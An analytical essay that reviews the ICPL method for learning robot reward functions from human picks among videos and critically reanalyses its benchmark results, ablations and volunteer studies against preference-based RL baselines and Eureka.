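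In one example, Alice is designing a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward function depends only on price, so the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. Alice thinks she is finished, but her reward function has no penalty for overnight flights because they haven't affected any choice so far. The program later buys an overnight flight.

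Active inverse reward design would instead offer Alice two reward functions that both ignore stops. One picks a $6 overnight flight and the other picks an $8 daytime flight. Neither reward function is what she wants, but her choice gives evidence about whether she minds flying overnight. Suppose the system considers it equally likely that she would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight and that she doesn't care. Suppose also that $\beta$ is 1 and the flights have the same number of stops. If she minds, the daytime flight is better by $1, and she picks it with a probability of 73%. If she doesn't care, the overnight flight is better by $2, and she picks the daytime one with a probability of 12%. When she picks the daytime flight, the probability that she minds rises from 50% to $0.73/(0.73 + 0.12)$, or 86%.

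The system selects its candidates by how much it expects to learn from the answer:

$$H[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_{R^*}\big[H[\text{answer} \mid R^*]\big].$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the system can't predict the answer, and the second is low when Alice could answer easily. The question about the $6 and $8 flights provides 0.3 bits of information. Asking her to choose between the $6 flight with a stop and the $7 nonstop flight provides almost none, since she would pick the nonstop flight either way.

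Mindermann and colleagues tested this on flight shopping with 20 features per flight and on a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five randomly selected questions, choosing from small sets of candidates led to better decisions in new environments than choosing once from all the reward functions. Active selection of the questions improved the results further. All the answers came from a program that made errors at exactly the rate the system assumed, so the results are probably better than real people would achieve. Like ICPL, the method can't learn the weight of anything that never appears in training.

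ICPL draws a much stronger conclusion from a choice than these formulas allow, because it keeps the whole winning program. A reversed penalty on joint force and a correct one lead to practically the same running, so under inverse reward design the volunteer's picks would give almost no evidence about which is right, even though the winning program contains the reversed one.

The calculation wouldn't require training more policies, because ICPL already trains six per round. A system could record each policy's average speed, force and posture, then use the formula to update its estimate of how much the volunteer cares about each feature. It would need a list of features that might matter, however, and a language model may be the best available source of that list.

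The most direct remedy is to observe choices in more than one environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments, then combines them by treating each as evidence about the intended reward function. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) proposes searching for environments where the current reward function is likely to fail, so that the designer can revise it. In tests with a simulated designer, this worked better than picking environments at random or picking those that looked most difficult. One of the most useful environments was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the self-driving car crashed.

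In ICPL, also filming each humanoid on a slope or a slippery floor would take little extra work, but it would test only the policy. Testing the reward function means using it to train a new policy in each environment, at about 33 minutes per candidate. Doing this only for the five round winners, just before the volunteer makes the final choice, would save most of that time.

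## Does the loop find good rewards when the chooser makes no mistakes?

A simulated chooser never misjudges a video, so testing ICPL with one shows whether the rest of the loop works, especially whether a language model can turn correct picks into better reward functions. Yu and colleagues ran this test on nine tasks from the IsaacGym benchmark with GPT-4-0613, running each method five times per task.

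In the two simple tasks, the agent balances a pole on a cart or a ball on a table, and the score is how long it keeps it balanced. In the other seven, a quadcopter hovers near a fixed point, Anymal follows velocity commands, a four-legged "ant" and the humanoid run, the Franka robot arm opens a cabinet, and two robot hands, ShadowHand and AllegroHand, turn an object to one target orientation after another.

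The baselines were three kinds of preference-based reinforcement learning. All three start with a reward model that knows nothing about the task and fit it to comparisons:

- PrefPPO is close to the method of Christiano and colleagues. It trains the agent with PPO, as ICPL does.
- PEBBLE uses an algorithm called SAC, which stores the agent's past experience and reuses it. PEBBLE rescores everything in the store whenever the reward model changes.
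- SURF is PEBBLE with extra training data. When the reward model is confident about which of two runs is better, SURF treats that prediction as another answer.

Each baseline got 49, 150, 1,500 or 15,000 comparisons. Yu and colleagues also ran Eureka, whose prompt includes the true task score, as a rough upper limit on what ICPL could achieve. They had it produce six working candidates per round, the same as ICPL.

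This table gives the best of five runs for the seven harder tasks. The third column gives the highest score that any of the three baselines reached with any number of comparisons. Higher scores are better on every task. The scores for Quadcopter and Anymal are errors with a minus sign, so a perfect score is 0.

| Task | PEBBLE, 15,000 comparisons | Best baseline result | Open-loop baseline | Eureka | ICPL, 49 comparisons |
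|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.023 | −0.020 |
| Anymal | −0.730 | −0.730 | −0.016 | −0.003 | −0.007 |
| Ant | 8.543 | 9.364 | 9.350 | 10.86 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid | 6.162 | 6.162 | 8.306 | 9.059 | 9.227 |
| Franka | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| ShadowHand | 0.246 | 0.320 | 9.476 | 11.532 | 13.231 |
| AllegroHand | 0.276 | 0.281 | 23.876 | 25.250 | 25.030 |

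ICPL beat every baseline on seven tasks. The difference was largest on the two hand tasks, which are scored by consecutive successes. ICPL's best ShadowHand policy reached about 13 targets in a row, while PEBBLE's usually failed to reach one. Every method scored 499 on the two balancing tasks. The language model wrote a correct reward function for these tasks on its first attempt, so five comparisons were enough to pick it out.

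### The claim of 30 times fewer comparisons

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of at least 30. That figure matches the increase from 49 comparisons to 1,500, a factor of 31. The baselines were still behind with 15,000 comparisons, a factor of 306. No baseline caught up in the experiment, so the results can't show how many times fewer comparisons ICPL needs.

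More comparisons may not be enough to find a good reward. PEBBLE scored 0.263, 0.269, 0.254 and 0.246 on ShadowHand with 49, 150, 1,500 and 15,000 comparisons. Using about 300 times as many comparisons didn't raise the score, so something other than their number was limiting it.

One possible cause is how Yu and colleagues adapted the baselines. PrefPPO normally compares short segments of equal length, but runs in these tasks vary in length because some end early. Yu and colleagues tried padding the short runs and cutting everything into segments, but this worked poorly, so they compared whole runs instead. They also left out the part of SURF that creates extra training examples by altering existing ones.

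Comparing whole runs of different lengths can teach a reward model very little. Suppose one humanoid stays up for 400 steps and another for 100, and the chooser prefers the first. A reward model that gives a constant 0.02 per step assigns them totals of 8 and 2. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts the chooser's answer with 99.8% confidence, so training on the comparison teaches the model almost nothing about running. A constant reward would be good enough for the two balancing tasks, where the only goal is to last longer, and those are the only tasks on which the baselines matched ICPL. This explanation is a guess, but Christiano and colleagues came close to ordinary training on several simulated robot tasks with 700 comparisons of short clips, so a failure with 15,000 needs explaining. Training an agent directly on the reward that generated the answers would show whether the reward model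 or the agent's training caused the failure.

For the baselines' comparisons, the simulated chooser used each task's hand-written dense reward, which gives credit for partial progress, instead of the task score. Yu and colleagues regard this as an advantage for the baselines because the dense reward is more informative. They also tried PrefPPO with answers based on the task score and describe the performance as similar, though some scores changed a lot. With 15,000 comparisons, the quadcopter's error rose from 0.25 to 1.32, while the humanoid's score improved from 1.32 to 1.87. None of these results comes near ICPL's, so the choice of reward behind the answers doesn't explain the gap.

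Computing time doesn't either, at least for PEBBLE. On the humanoid task, Yu and colleagues measured 16.6 hours for PEBBLE with 1,500 comparisons and 16.4 hours for ICPL. PrefPPO took 2.2 hours, so someone could have run it seven times in the time ICPL took.

### What the language model contributes before any choice

The baselines also start with less information about the task. ICPL's language model gets a task description and part of the simulator's code, and it learned a good deal about robots in training. The baselines' reward models have to learn from comparisons alone that the reward should depend on a simulated ant's forward speed and not on the angle of its left hind leg.

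The open-loop baseline, which keeps the best of 30 reward functions written without feedback, separates this prior knowledge from the effect of the picks. The other three baselines were each tested with four numbers of comparisons on the seven harder tasks, and the open-loop baseline beat 83 of the 84 results. The exception was PEBBLE with 1,500 comparisons on Ant, which won by 0.014.

Most of ICPL's advantage over preference-based learning therefore exists before anyone picks a video. On ShadowHand, the best preference-based baseline scored 0.3, the open-loop baseline 9.5 and ICPL 13.2, so the open-loop baseline closed about 71% of the gap without feedback. The share is about 70% for Humanoid, 90% for Quadcopter, 95% for AllegroHand, 99% for Anymal and 100% for Franka. Ant is the only task where feedback accounts for the whole difference.

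Feedback still helped. Yu and colleagues calculate that ICPL improved on the open-loop score by an average of 27.4% across five of the tasks. Quadcopter raises this average with a 52.4% improvement (an error of 0.020 instead of 0.041). The other four tasks average 21%, ranging from 5% for AllegroHand to 40% for ShadowHand.

The open-loop baseline also takes less human effort than ICPL. Finding the best of 30 videos takes 29 comparisons, 20 fewer than an ICPL run. One person can make them in one sitting after training has finished, and the 30 policies can train at the same time if enough computers are available. Using 49 comparisons to choose among 50 candidates would probably add little. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 50 is on average only 0.2 standard deviations higher than the best of 30.

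At least on these tasks, most of ICPL's efficiency comes from giving a language model the simulator's code, which is a huge improvement on starting from nothing. Repeatedly picking and rewriting reward functions adds a smaller improvement, mainly for Ant and ShadowHand. A fairer test of the picking and rewriting would give the preference-based method the same head start, for instance by taking the reward terms from a program the language model wrote and using comparisons to set their weights.

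### The best of 150 policies

Yu and colleagues score each policy by its highest result at any regular check during training. For ICPL, they then keep the best of six policies in each round, the best of five rounds, and the best of five runs. An ICPL score in the table is therefore the best of 150 policies, while a baseline score is the best of only five.

Taking the best of more attempts raises the score even if the attempts are no better. Suppose two methods both produce policies whose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The best of five policies from one method will score about 7.3 on average, and the best of 150 from the other will score about 10.3.

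Choosing the best of six videos and then the best of five winners is part of ICPL, but choosing the best of five runs is not. To get the published score, a person would have to complete five runs and then compare the five results, which takes 5 × 49 + 4 = 249 comparisons. The baselines are also scored on their best run, so the ratio between them and ICPL doesn't change, but someone with time for a single run should expect a lower score than the one in the table. In the 2026 version, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their main measure reflects the strongest candidate "rather than a plain average-run score". They also calculated mean scores and report that ICPL's are consistently better than the baselines'.

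The published standard deviations give an independent check. If five runs have a highest score of $M$ and a standard deviation of $s$, their mean $\bar{x}$ must satisfy

$$M - 2s \;\le\; \bar{x} \;\le\; M - \tfrac{s}{2}.$$

The mean is lowest when one run did well and the other four tied below it, and highest when four runs tied at the top and one did badly. This gives the following limits:

| Task and method | Best of five runs | Standard deviation | Possible mean |
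|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, ICPL | 12.04 | 1.69 | 8.7 to 11.2 |
| Ant, open loop | 9.35 | 2.34 | 4.7 to 8.2 |
| Ant, PEBBLE, 1,500 comparisons | 9.36 | 0.71 | 7.9 to 9.0 |
| ShadowHand, ICPL | 13.23 | 1.88 | 9.5 to 12.3 |
| ShadowHand, open loop | 9.48 | 2.44 | 4.6 to 8.3 |
| Anymal, ICPL | −0.007 | 0.35 | −0.71 to −0.18 |
| Franka, ICPL | 0.9999 | 0.24 | 0.52 to 0.88 |

The last two rows show that reporting only the best run can hide much weaker average performance. ICPL's best Anymal run followed its commands almost perfectly, but the average error across the five runs was more than 20 times the best run's error. For Franka, the best run opened the cabinet practically every time, while the average run did so at most 88% of the time.

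However, the limits also strengthen the case for feedback, because on both Ant and ShadowHand even the lowest possible mean for ICPL is above the highest possible mean for the open-loop baseline. The open-loop runs varied more, so counting only the best run helps the baseline more than it helps ICPL. If scores are roughly normal, the mean for Ant would be about 10.1 with ICPL and 6.6 without feedback, a bigger gap than the one between the two best runs. For someone who can do only one run, this reliability may be feedback's most useful benefit.

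The same correction makes the open-loop baseline look worse compared with PEBBLE. Their best Ant runs were nearly tied, but PEBBLE's five runs had similar scores, so its typical run was probably about 2 points better than the baseline's. The baseline, which uses only prior knowledge, needed some luck to match PEBBLE on Ant.

### Which parts of the prompt help

Yu and colleagues tested what the parts of ICPL's prompt contribute by removing three of them one after another: the reward traces of earlier winners, the descriptions of how winners differ, and the worst example. The removals are cumulative, so each column in this table leaves out one more part than the column before it. Standard deviations are in brackets.

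| Task | Full prompt | No earlier traces | Also no descriptions | Also no worst example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.020 (0.09) | −0.034 (0.05) | −0.022 (0.14) | −0.014 (0.03) |
| Anymal | −0.007 (0.35) | −0.387 (0.26) | −0.009 (0.38) | −0.014 (0.42) |
| Ant | 12.04 (1.69) | 10.50 (0.45) | 10.53 (0.39) | 11.97 (0.71) |
| Humanoid | 9.23 (0.93) | 8.34 (0.60) | 9.42 (2.10) | 8.21 (2.88) |
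| Franka | 1.00 (0.24) | 1.00 (0.25) | 1.00 (0.18) | 0.51 (0.06) |
| ShadowHand | 13.23 (1.88) | 10.77 (2.30) | 11.63 (1.25) | 13.66 (1.83) |
| AllegroHand | 25.03 (3.72) | 25.64 (9.46) | 23.74 (8.80) | 25.39 (3.42) |

The last two columns differ only in whether the worst example is included. Scores are higher without it on four of the seven tasks: Quadcopter, Ant, ShadowHand and AllegroHand. The standard deviations are too large to conclude much for most tasks, but the results for Ant and Franka are clearer. On Ant, the average run did better without the worst example, where the limits for the mean are 10.6 to 11.6, compared with 9.8 to 10.3 with it. On Franka, the average run did much better with it.

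Finding the worst video takes 20 of the 49 comparisons in an ICPL run and may not help. Without that step, a run needs 29 comparisons, the same number as choosing the best of 30 open-loop videos. However, Yu and colleagues didn't test the full prompt with only the worst example removed, and that example might be more useful when the prompt also includes the history of earlier winners.

Their conclusion that earlier traces are important rests on the second column, where five of the seven scores are lower than with the full prompt. But removing the descriptions as well brought most of those scores back up. Anymal's error rose from 0.007 to 0.387 when the traces were removed, then fell to 0.009 when the descriptions were removed too. Descriptions might mislead the model when it can't see the traces they refer to, but luck is a simpler explanation, given standard deviations of around 0.3.

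Franka's 0.51 is also odd. Yu and colleagues later left this task out of their trials with volunteers because the language model could write a correct reward function without feedback. Yet in five runs with the barest prompt, none of the 150 policies opened the cabinet much more than half the time. The first round is the same in every version because there is no feedback yet, so these runs must have started badly. They may then have stayed bad because the model kept editing a poor program. The open-loop baseline can't get stuck this way because it writes each candidate from scratch.

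Yu and colleagues argue for the full prompt because it finished in the top two on eight of nine tasks. Three of those eight tasks do little to separate the versions, since all of them tied on the two balancing tasks and all but one scored practically 1 on Franka. On the other six tasks, the full prompt finished in the top two five times. The open-loop baseline never did, so only the four versions with feedback were competing for those places. If those four were equally good, any given one would finish in the top two on at least five of the six tasks about 11% of the time. The full prompt is a reasonable default, but the experiment doesn't show that its extra parts are worth having.

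### Do the choices matter, or only the automatic feedback?

All four versions in that table keep the latest winner's component values, which the computer produces without anyone's judgement. Some of the improvement could come from these values and the prompt's tips for interpreting them, so none of the versions shows how much the picks contribute by themselves.

Yu and colleagues cite improvement over successive rounds as evidence of preference learning. On Ant and ShadowHand, average scores rose fairly steadily from the first round, but they chose these two tasks because they had the largest gains over the open-loop baseline. An earlier version of the paper reported that, for most of the seven harder tasks, the best policy came from round four or five. If the five rounds were independent samples of equal quality, the best policy would come from one of the last two 40% of the time, so there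 was probably some improvement. But the tips and component values could have caused all of it, without any preference learning.

Assigning the labels at random would separate the two explanations. After each round, a program would randomly pick two of the six reward functions and call one good and the other bad. Everything else would stay the same, including the component values, the tips and the method for scoring the final result. These runs would contain automatic feedback but no information about anyone's preferences. Their advantage over the open-loop baseline would measure what the automatic feedback contributes, and ICPL's advantage over them would measure what the picks contribute.

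On Ant, for example, ICPL's best run scored 12.04, which was 2.69 more than the open-loop baseline. If runs with random labels scored 11.5, the picks would account for only 0.54 of that gain, and if they scored 9.5, the picks would account for 2.54. Random labels could also do worse than the open-loop baseline, because the model would often spend a round editing a poor program. In that case the picks would account for more than 2.69.

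Yu and colleagues report no run of this kind. It would need no volunteers, and the only new code would be a random number generator. At about 16 hours per run, five runs on Ant and five on ShadowHand would take roughly a week on one machine.

The comparison with Eureka also doesn't show whether the model learns from the picks. ICPL scored higher than Eureka on four of the seven tasks and lower on two, even though Eureka gives its model the task scores. This suggests that the exact scores add little once the model knows which candidate was best, perhaps because the pick conveys nearly everything useful in them. But Eureka also selects the candidate with the highest task score in each round, and its prompt has the same tips and component values. If most of the improvement comes from these shared features, the two methods would perform about equally whether or not the model learned anything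 from the picks.

Each pick determines which program the model edits, so ICPL could clearly beat random labels even if the model didn't infer what the chooser likes. One could test for this by keeping the true winner in each round but asking the model for arbitrary variations of it, with no labels and no mention of the task. If that performed as well as ICPL, the method would work by selection, with the language model only supplying variations to choose from. People could still use it to get the behaviour they want, but they couldn't expect the model to work out an unstated wish from a few picks.

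### The same results since 2024

Yu and colleagues first posted their paper in October 2024. The version for the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026 adds PEBBLE and SURF, but ICPL's scores with a simulated chooser are unchanged and still come from GPT-4-0613. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with a current model.

In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) train transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to handle new decision-making tasks using preferences as the only feedback, both in training and in use. They also rely on in-context learning, but they don't test whether a language model can improve a reward function from a person's best and worst picks.

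A newer model could make feedback either less or more useful. It would probably write better reward functions on the first attempt, which would raise the open-loop score and leave less for feedback to improve. On Franka, there is already nothing left to gain. But it might also be better at inferring why one program beat another, which would make feedback more useful on tasks like Ant.

Such a test would need new tasks, because the Eureka and ICPL papers print winning reward functions for the humanoid in full, and current models may well have been trained on them. Yu and colleagues take the open-loop baseline's lower scores as a sign that GPT-4 hadn't memorised the right reward functions, but that argument will be harder to make for these newer models.

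## Does it still work when people do the choosing?

Yu and colleagues used posters on a university campus to recruit seven volunteers. They were students aged 19 to 30, two women and five men, and none had worked with these tasks before. Five of them chose videos for tasks from the IsaacGym benchmark. The other two worked on a new task, in which a humanoid has to jump like a real person. GPT-4o wrote the reward functions in all these trials.

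The benchmark trials covered five of the nine tasks, leaving out Anymal, which is too hard to judge by eye, and three others that need no feedback.

It isn't clear how many people judged each task. Yu and colleagues write that every volunteer had "a specific task" but also ran "five experiments, one for each task". The first phrase suggests that one volunteer did all five runs of a task, and the second that five volunteers each did every task once. Either way, there were 25 runs in total and five scores per task.

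If one person did all five runs of a task, the spread of the scores reflects only randomness in the model's output and in training, and the result might depend on that person's judgment. If five people did one run each, the spread also includes differences between people, so a small spread would show that different volunteers got similar results.

### Results on the benchmark tasks

This table compares the volunteers' best run on each task with the best run of the open-loop baseline, which gets no feedback. Standard deviations across five runs are in brackets.

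| Task | Open-loop baseline | ICPL with volunteers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.0410 (0.32) | −0.0183 (0.29) | 55.4% |
| Ant | 9.350 (2.35) | 11.142 (0.37) | 19.2% |
| Humanoid | 8.306 (1.63) | 8.392 (0.53) | 1.0% |
| ShadowHand | 9.476 (2.44) | 10.740 (0.92) | 13.3% |
| AllegroHand | 23.876 (7.91) | 24.134 (6.52) | 1.1% |

The volunteers' scores are higher than the baseline's on all five tasks, although Yu and colleagues report an improvement on three. They may have counted the gains of about 1% on Humanoid and AllegroHand as ties, which would be reasonable.

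They also report an average gain of 18.4%, but the five gains in their table average 18.0%. More than half of that comes from Quadcopter, and without it the average is 8.7%. The score in Quadcopter is the negative distance to a target point. Assuming the simulator measures in metres, the volunteers' best quadcopter hovered about 2 centimetres closer to the target than the baseline's. This counts as a 55% improvement because both distances are tiny. The standard deviations are about 13 times the difference, so it could easily be luck. Volunteers judged this task by whether the quadcopter moved quickly and then held steady, and they probably couldn't see a difference of 2 centimetres.

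The best of five runs is a poor guide to what one volunteer can expect from one run. The humanoid run described earlier, in which the volunteer mixed up the two fastest robots, ended with a score of 6.983. If it was one of the five, that volunteer did 17% worse than the published figure. The limits used above for simulated choosers also apply here, and they give a range for the average run:

| Task | Possible mean, open loop | Possible mean, volunteers |
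|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.68 to −0.20 | −0.60 to −0.16 |
| Ant | 4.7 to 8.2 | 10.4 to 11.0 |
| Humanoid | 5.0 to 7.5 | 7.3 to 8.1 |
| ShadowHand | 4.6 to 8.3 | 8.9 to 10.3 |
| AllegroHand | 8.1 to 19.9 | 11.1 to 20.9 |

On Ant and ShadowHand, the volunteers' average run was clearly better than the baseline's, and on Ant it also beat the baseline's best run. Their average run was probably better on Humanoid too, where the ranges barely overlap, so the 1% gain in best scores understates how much better a typical run was. On Quadcopter and AllegroHand, the differences could be due to chance.

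### Was it the volunteers or the newer model?

Different language models also wrote the reward functions in the two columns. Yu and colleagues reused the baseline scores from their tests with GPT-4-0613, while the volunteers used GPT-4o. If GPT-4o writes better reward functions on the first attempt, some of the volunteers' advantage comes from the model rather than from their choices.

If the Ant scores are roughly normal, the volunteers' average run scored about 10.7, compared with about 10.1 for the simulated chooser. A person who sometimes picks the wrong video shouldn't do better than a program that never does, so either the newer model helped or the volunteers were lucky. Rerunning the open-loop baseline with GPT-4o would show how much the newer model contributed and wouldn't require volunteers.

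Another difference between the columns favours the baseline. Its score is the highest among 30 reward functions according to the task score, so in effect a perfect chooser picked the winner. A person looking through the same 30 videos would sometimes pick a slower robot. The volunteers' results include mistakes of this kind, at least within each round. (It's less clear whether they include mistakes in the final choice. Yu and colleagues define a run's score once as that of the video the volunteer chose at the end and once as the highest score among the volunteer's picks.)

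On ShadowHand, the volunteers' best run gained about a third as much over the baseline as the simulated chooser's did, and on Ant about two thirds as much. So choosers' mistakes may have reduced the benefit of feedback, but they didn't eliminate it. It is still unknown how much of that benefit came from the volunteers' choices, because their prompts also contained the automatic feedback.

### Teaching a humanoid to jump

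People aren't really needed for the benchmark tasks, because a program can read the task score. The jumping task is a better test of what ICPL is for, because nobody had a formula for its goal, which was given as "to make humanoid jump like a real human".

The most common result was what Yu and colleagues call a "leg-lift jump", with one leg raised. Lifting the leg raises the humanoid's centre of mass, and bringing it down late keeps the humanoid in the air longer. A program that measured height off the ground would count this as a jump, but it doesn't look much like a person jumping.

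The volunteer described earlier passed over these jumps in the first round and chose a two-legged attempt that never left the ground. That run lasted six rounds, one more than on the benchmark tasks. By the last two rounds, the humanoid bent both legs, leaned forward at the hips to shift its weight, and jumped.

For comparison, Yu and colleagues ran the open-loop baseline on the same task. They did five experiments, each with six batches of six reward functions, and a volunteer picked the best video. Twenty other people then watched that video and one from ICPL, in random order, and 17 preferred the ICPL jump.

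The baseline's video was the best of 180, while a six-round ICPL run produces only 36. The first round of ICPL is also open-loop, and one of its six candidates already seemed to be attempting a two-legged jump. If that rate is typical, about 30 of the baseline's 180 humanoids were making similar attempts, yet its best video still lost clearly. This suggests that the later rounds developed the movement, and that the volunteer didn't just find it among the candidates. But the rate comes from one batch of six, so the true rate could be much lower.

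### What 17 votes out of 20 can show

If people had no preference between the two videos, each vote would be like a coin toss. The probability of 17 or more votes for ICPL would then be

$$\frac{\binom{20}{17}+\binom{20}{18}+\binom{20}{19}+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}} = \frac{1351}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.0013.$$

So the result is very unlikely to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the share of people like the raters who would prefer this ICPL video is 62% to 97%. The raters were students aged 23 to 28, 17 of them in graduate school. Their votes are also useful because they hadn't guided the humanoid. The volunteer who did might have grown fond of it or had an unusual idea of what a jump looks like.

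But all 20 people compared the same two videos, so their votes provide only one measurement of how often an ICPL run beats the baseline. If ICPL produced a better jump in only half of its runs, there would still be a 50% chance that the run shown was one of the good ones, and the vote would look the same. At the usual confidence level, one win in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%.

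Even that assumes the researchers showed a typical run. Yu and colleagues present the two-legged jump as an example of a successful run, so other runs may have gone worse. If someone shows the best of five runs, a 13% success rate per run gives an even chance that at least one is good.

Twenty votes could have shown more if they had been spread over five pairs of videos, with four raters for each. The baseline already had five experiments, so this would have taken five ICPL runs. The estimate for each pair would be rougher, but the votes would show whether ICPL wins regularly. Most of the extra work would be the four or so additional runs with volunteers.

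### Choosing a promising failure

The volunteer's first pick in the jumping task was a poor choice for the best video, but it makes sense as teaching if the volunteer picked the video they expected to lead to good results.

People seem to do this naturally when they train an agent. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing a green area. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise). Each dog's behaviour was scripted. For the first two episodes it was bad (it walked through the green), alright (it took a detour) or good (it took the shortest permitted path). In the third episode, every dog took the detour.

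Trainers' ratings of the first step of that detour depended heavily on how the dog had behaved before. The average was 9.8 if the dog had been bad and the step was an improvement, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour and so had made no progress, and −10.8 if it had been good. MacGlashan and colleagues call doing this deliberately "policy shaping", in which a trainer rewards an imperfect action while it improves the agent's behaviour and penalizes it afterwards.

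They model such feedback as the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than what the agent currently does:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then behaves as usual, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total it expects if it behaves as usual from $s$ onward. The advantage of an action is $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$. If crossing the green is worth 0, the detour 5 and the shortest path 10, the detour has an advantage of 5 for a bad dog, which usually crosses the green, and −5 for a good dog, which usually takes the shortest path.

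These trainers rated only the step in front of them, so they could praise a bad dog's detour without turning down anything better. The jumping volunteer, however, turned down humanoids that were already off the ground. Choosing a less successful candidate is worthwhile only if it improves faster. Suppose the leg-lift jump deserves 5 out of 10 and would improve by 0.5 per round, while the two-legged attempt deserves 2 and would improve by 1.5. They would be level after three rounds, and after five the two-legged jump would lead by 9.5 to 7.5. With only two rounds left, the leg-lift jump would be the better pick.

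A volunteer has to guess these rates of improvement from a video, but the language model edits the reward function, and a promising movement can come from an unpromising reward function. The one behind the two-legged attempt had no term for using both legs together, so the volunteer could have been wrong about where it would lead. The volunteer seems to have guessed well, since leg-lift candidates improved little in later rounds, but one success doesn't show that volunteers usually guess well.

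### Should the model expect to be taught?

If some people teach and others simply report what they like, a learner has to decide which to assume. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies the choice between assuming that a person is literal, acting directly on their goal, and assuming that they are pedagogic, acting so that the learner can work out the goal.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely, then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it puts the chance that grass is allowed at one third, but if it assumes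 the person is pedagogic, it concludes that grass is forbidden. If the person was actually literal, the robot that assumed otherwise may be certain that grass is forbidden when it is allowed.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Let $U(H,R)$ be how well a person and a robot do together. $H_0$ is the literal person and $H_1$ the pedagogic one, while $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the robots that expect each of them. Then

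$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1).$$

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best possible partner for the kind of person it is designed for. The middle step holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with $R_0$ as a literal person does. So mistaking a pedagogic person for a literal one is never worse than mistaking a literal person for a pedagogic one.

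Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, where some colours were safe and others carried a penalty. One group knew that another person would learn from their route. For both groups, the robot that assumed literal behaviour inferred the safe colours at least as well as the pedagogic robot. It did slightly better even with the people who were trying to teach, though that difference wasn't significant. A likely reason is that people vary in how much they teach.

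ICPL's prompt is literal in this sense, since it labels the chosen reward function as the good example. Going by this work, that is the safer default, because a model that treated every pick as a hint about something else would misinterpret volunteers who pick the highest jump. But the proof assumes that teaching doesn't hurt a literal learner, and an ICPL volunteer can't be sure of that because they never see the reward function they are choosing.

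In the jumping run, the model never saw the video, and its task description still called for a jump. Had it known that the good example stayed on the ground, it might have concluded that height didn't matter. In round two it lowered the temperature of the term for upward movement from 0.1 to 0.05, which more than doubled the extra reward for a rise of 3 centimetres in one step, from 0.35 to 0.82. The volunteer supplied the style of the jump by choosing a program, and the task description kept the model working on height. Choosing a promising failure is riskier when the description doesn't mention what the failure lacks. If someone picks a humanoid with a lovely stride that falls over after ten steps, and the description mentions only speed, the model has no particular reason to fix the falling.

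### Days of waiting

The volunteers had little to do, entering 11 numbers per run, or 275 across the 25 benchmark runs. But each run lasted two to three days, which adds up to 50 to 75 days of experiments, or 10 to 15 days per volunteer if they did their five runs one after another. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the wait of several hours per round and the small number of participants as limitations.

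Even for the humanoid, the slowest task in the benchmark, training took 16.4 hours, or about 3.3 hours per round, which is only between a quarter and a third of the two to three days. The rest was probably mostly time spent waiting for the volunteer to respond, because a round that finishes at midnight won't get a response until morning.

Long gaps between choices make choosing harder as well as slower. By the final choice, a volunteer may not have seen the first winner for two days, and their idea of a good run may have changed since. The gaps also make teaching harder, because a teacher needs to see how the learner responds. The dog trainers saw a response after every step, while an ICPL volunteer sees one every few hours and only four in a five-round run. Teaching a backflip, a task much like this jump, took Christiano and colleagues far more answers but less than an hour.

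More hardware would remove most of the wait. Yu and colleagues trained all the policies on a machine with a single A100 graphics processor. With six such machines, each round of the humanoid task would take about 33 minutes, and a volunteer could finish five rounds in an afternoon.

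## Would a different question, or a different judge, do better?

An ICPL volunteer spends days on a run and contributes 11 numbers. A volunteer willing to do that could also explain what is wrong with a video or compare many more pairs. Other systems collect these kinds of feedback from people, and some use a model as the judge so that nobody has to wait. There seems to be no experiment that compares them all with ICPL on the same tasks, so we can only compare them by how each one works and what its own team measured.

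### Correcting the robot in words

Eureka chooses by task score, so it needs no volunteers. Each run has five rounds of 16 candidates. Ma and colleagues tested it on 29 tasks, and its reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of them. When they removed the reward traces, which give values for the separate components, and left only task scores in the prompt, Eureka's average result on the IsaacGym tasks fell by 28.6%. ICPL's traces probably help in the same way.

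On the humanoid task, Eureka's best policy ran at 7.53 metres per second. The score measures only forward speed, so nothing in the search favoured a gait that people would like. Ma and colleagues therefore tried a version without the score. This version trained one policy per round instead of 16. A person watched the result and wrote a comment, which replaced the trace in the next prompt.

| Round | What the humanoid did | What the person asked for | What the model changed |
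|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jumped forward from a squat | Something more like running | Added rewards for moving the legs differently and staying upright, and a penalty for jumping |
| 2 | Waddled like a duck, with its torso very low | Upright running | Doubled the upright reward, added a reward for height and a penalty for a low torso |
| 3 | Hopped on one foot | Upright running | Added penalties for uneven leg use and for spinning, dropped both height terms |
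| 4 | (the comment was about the code) | The low-torso penalty back | Put it back |

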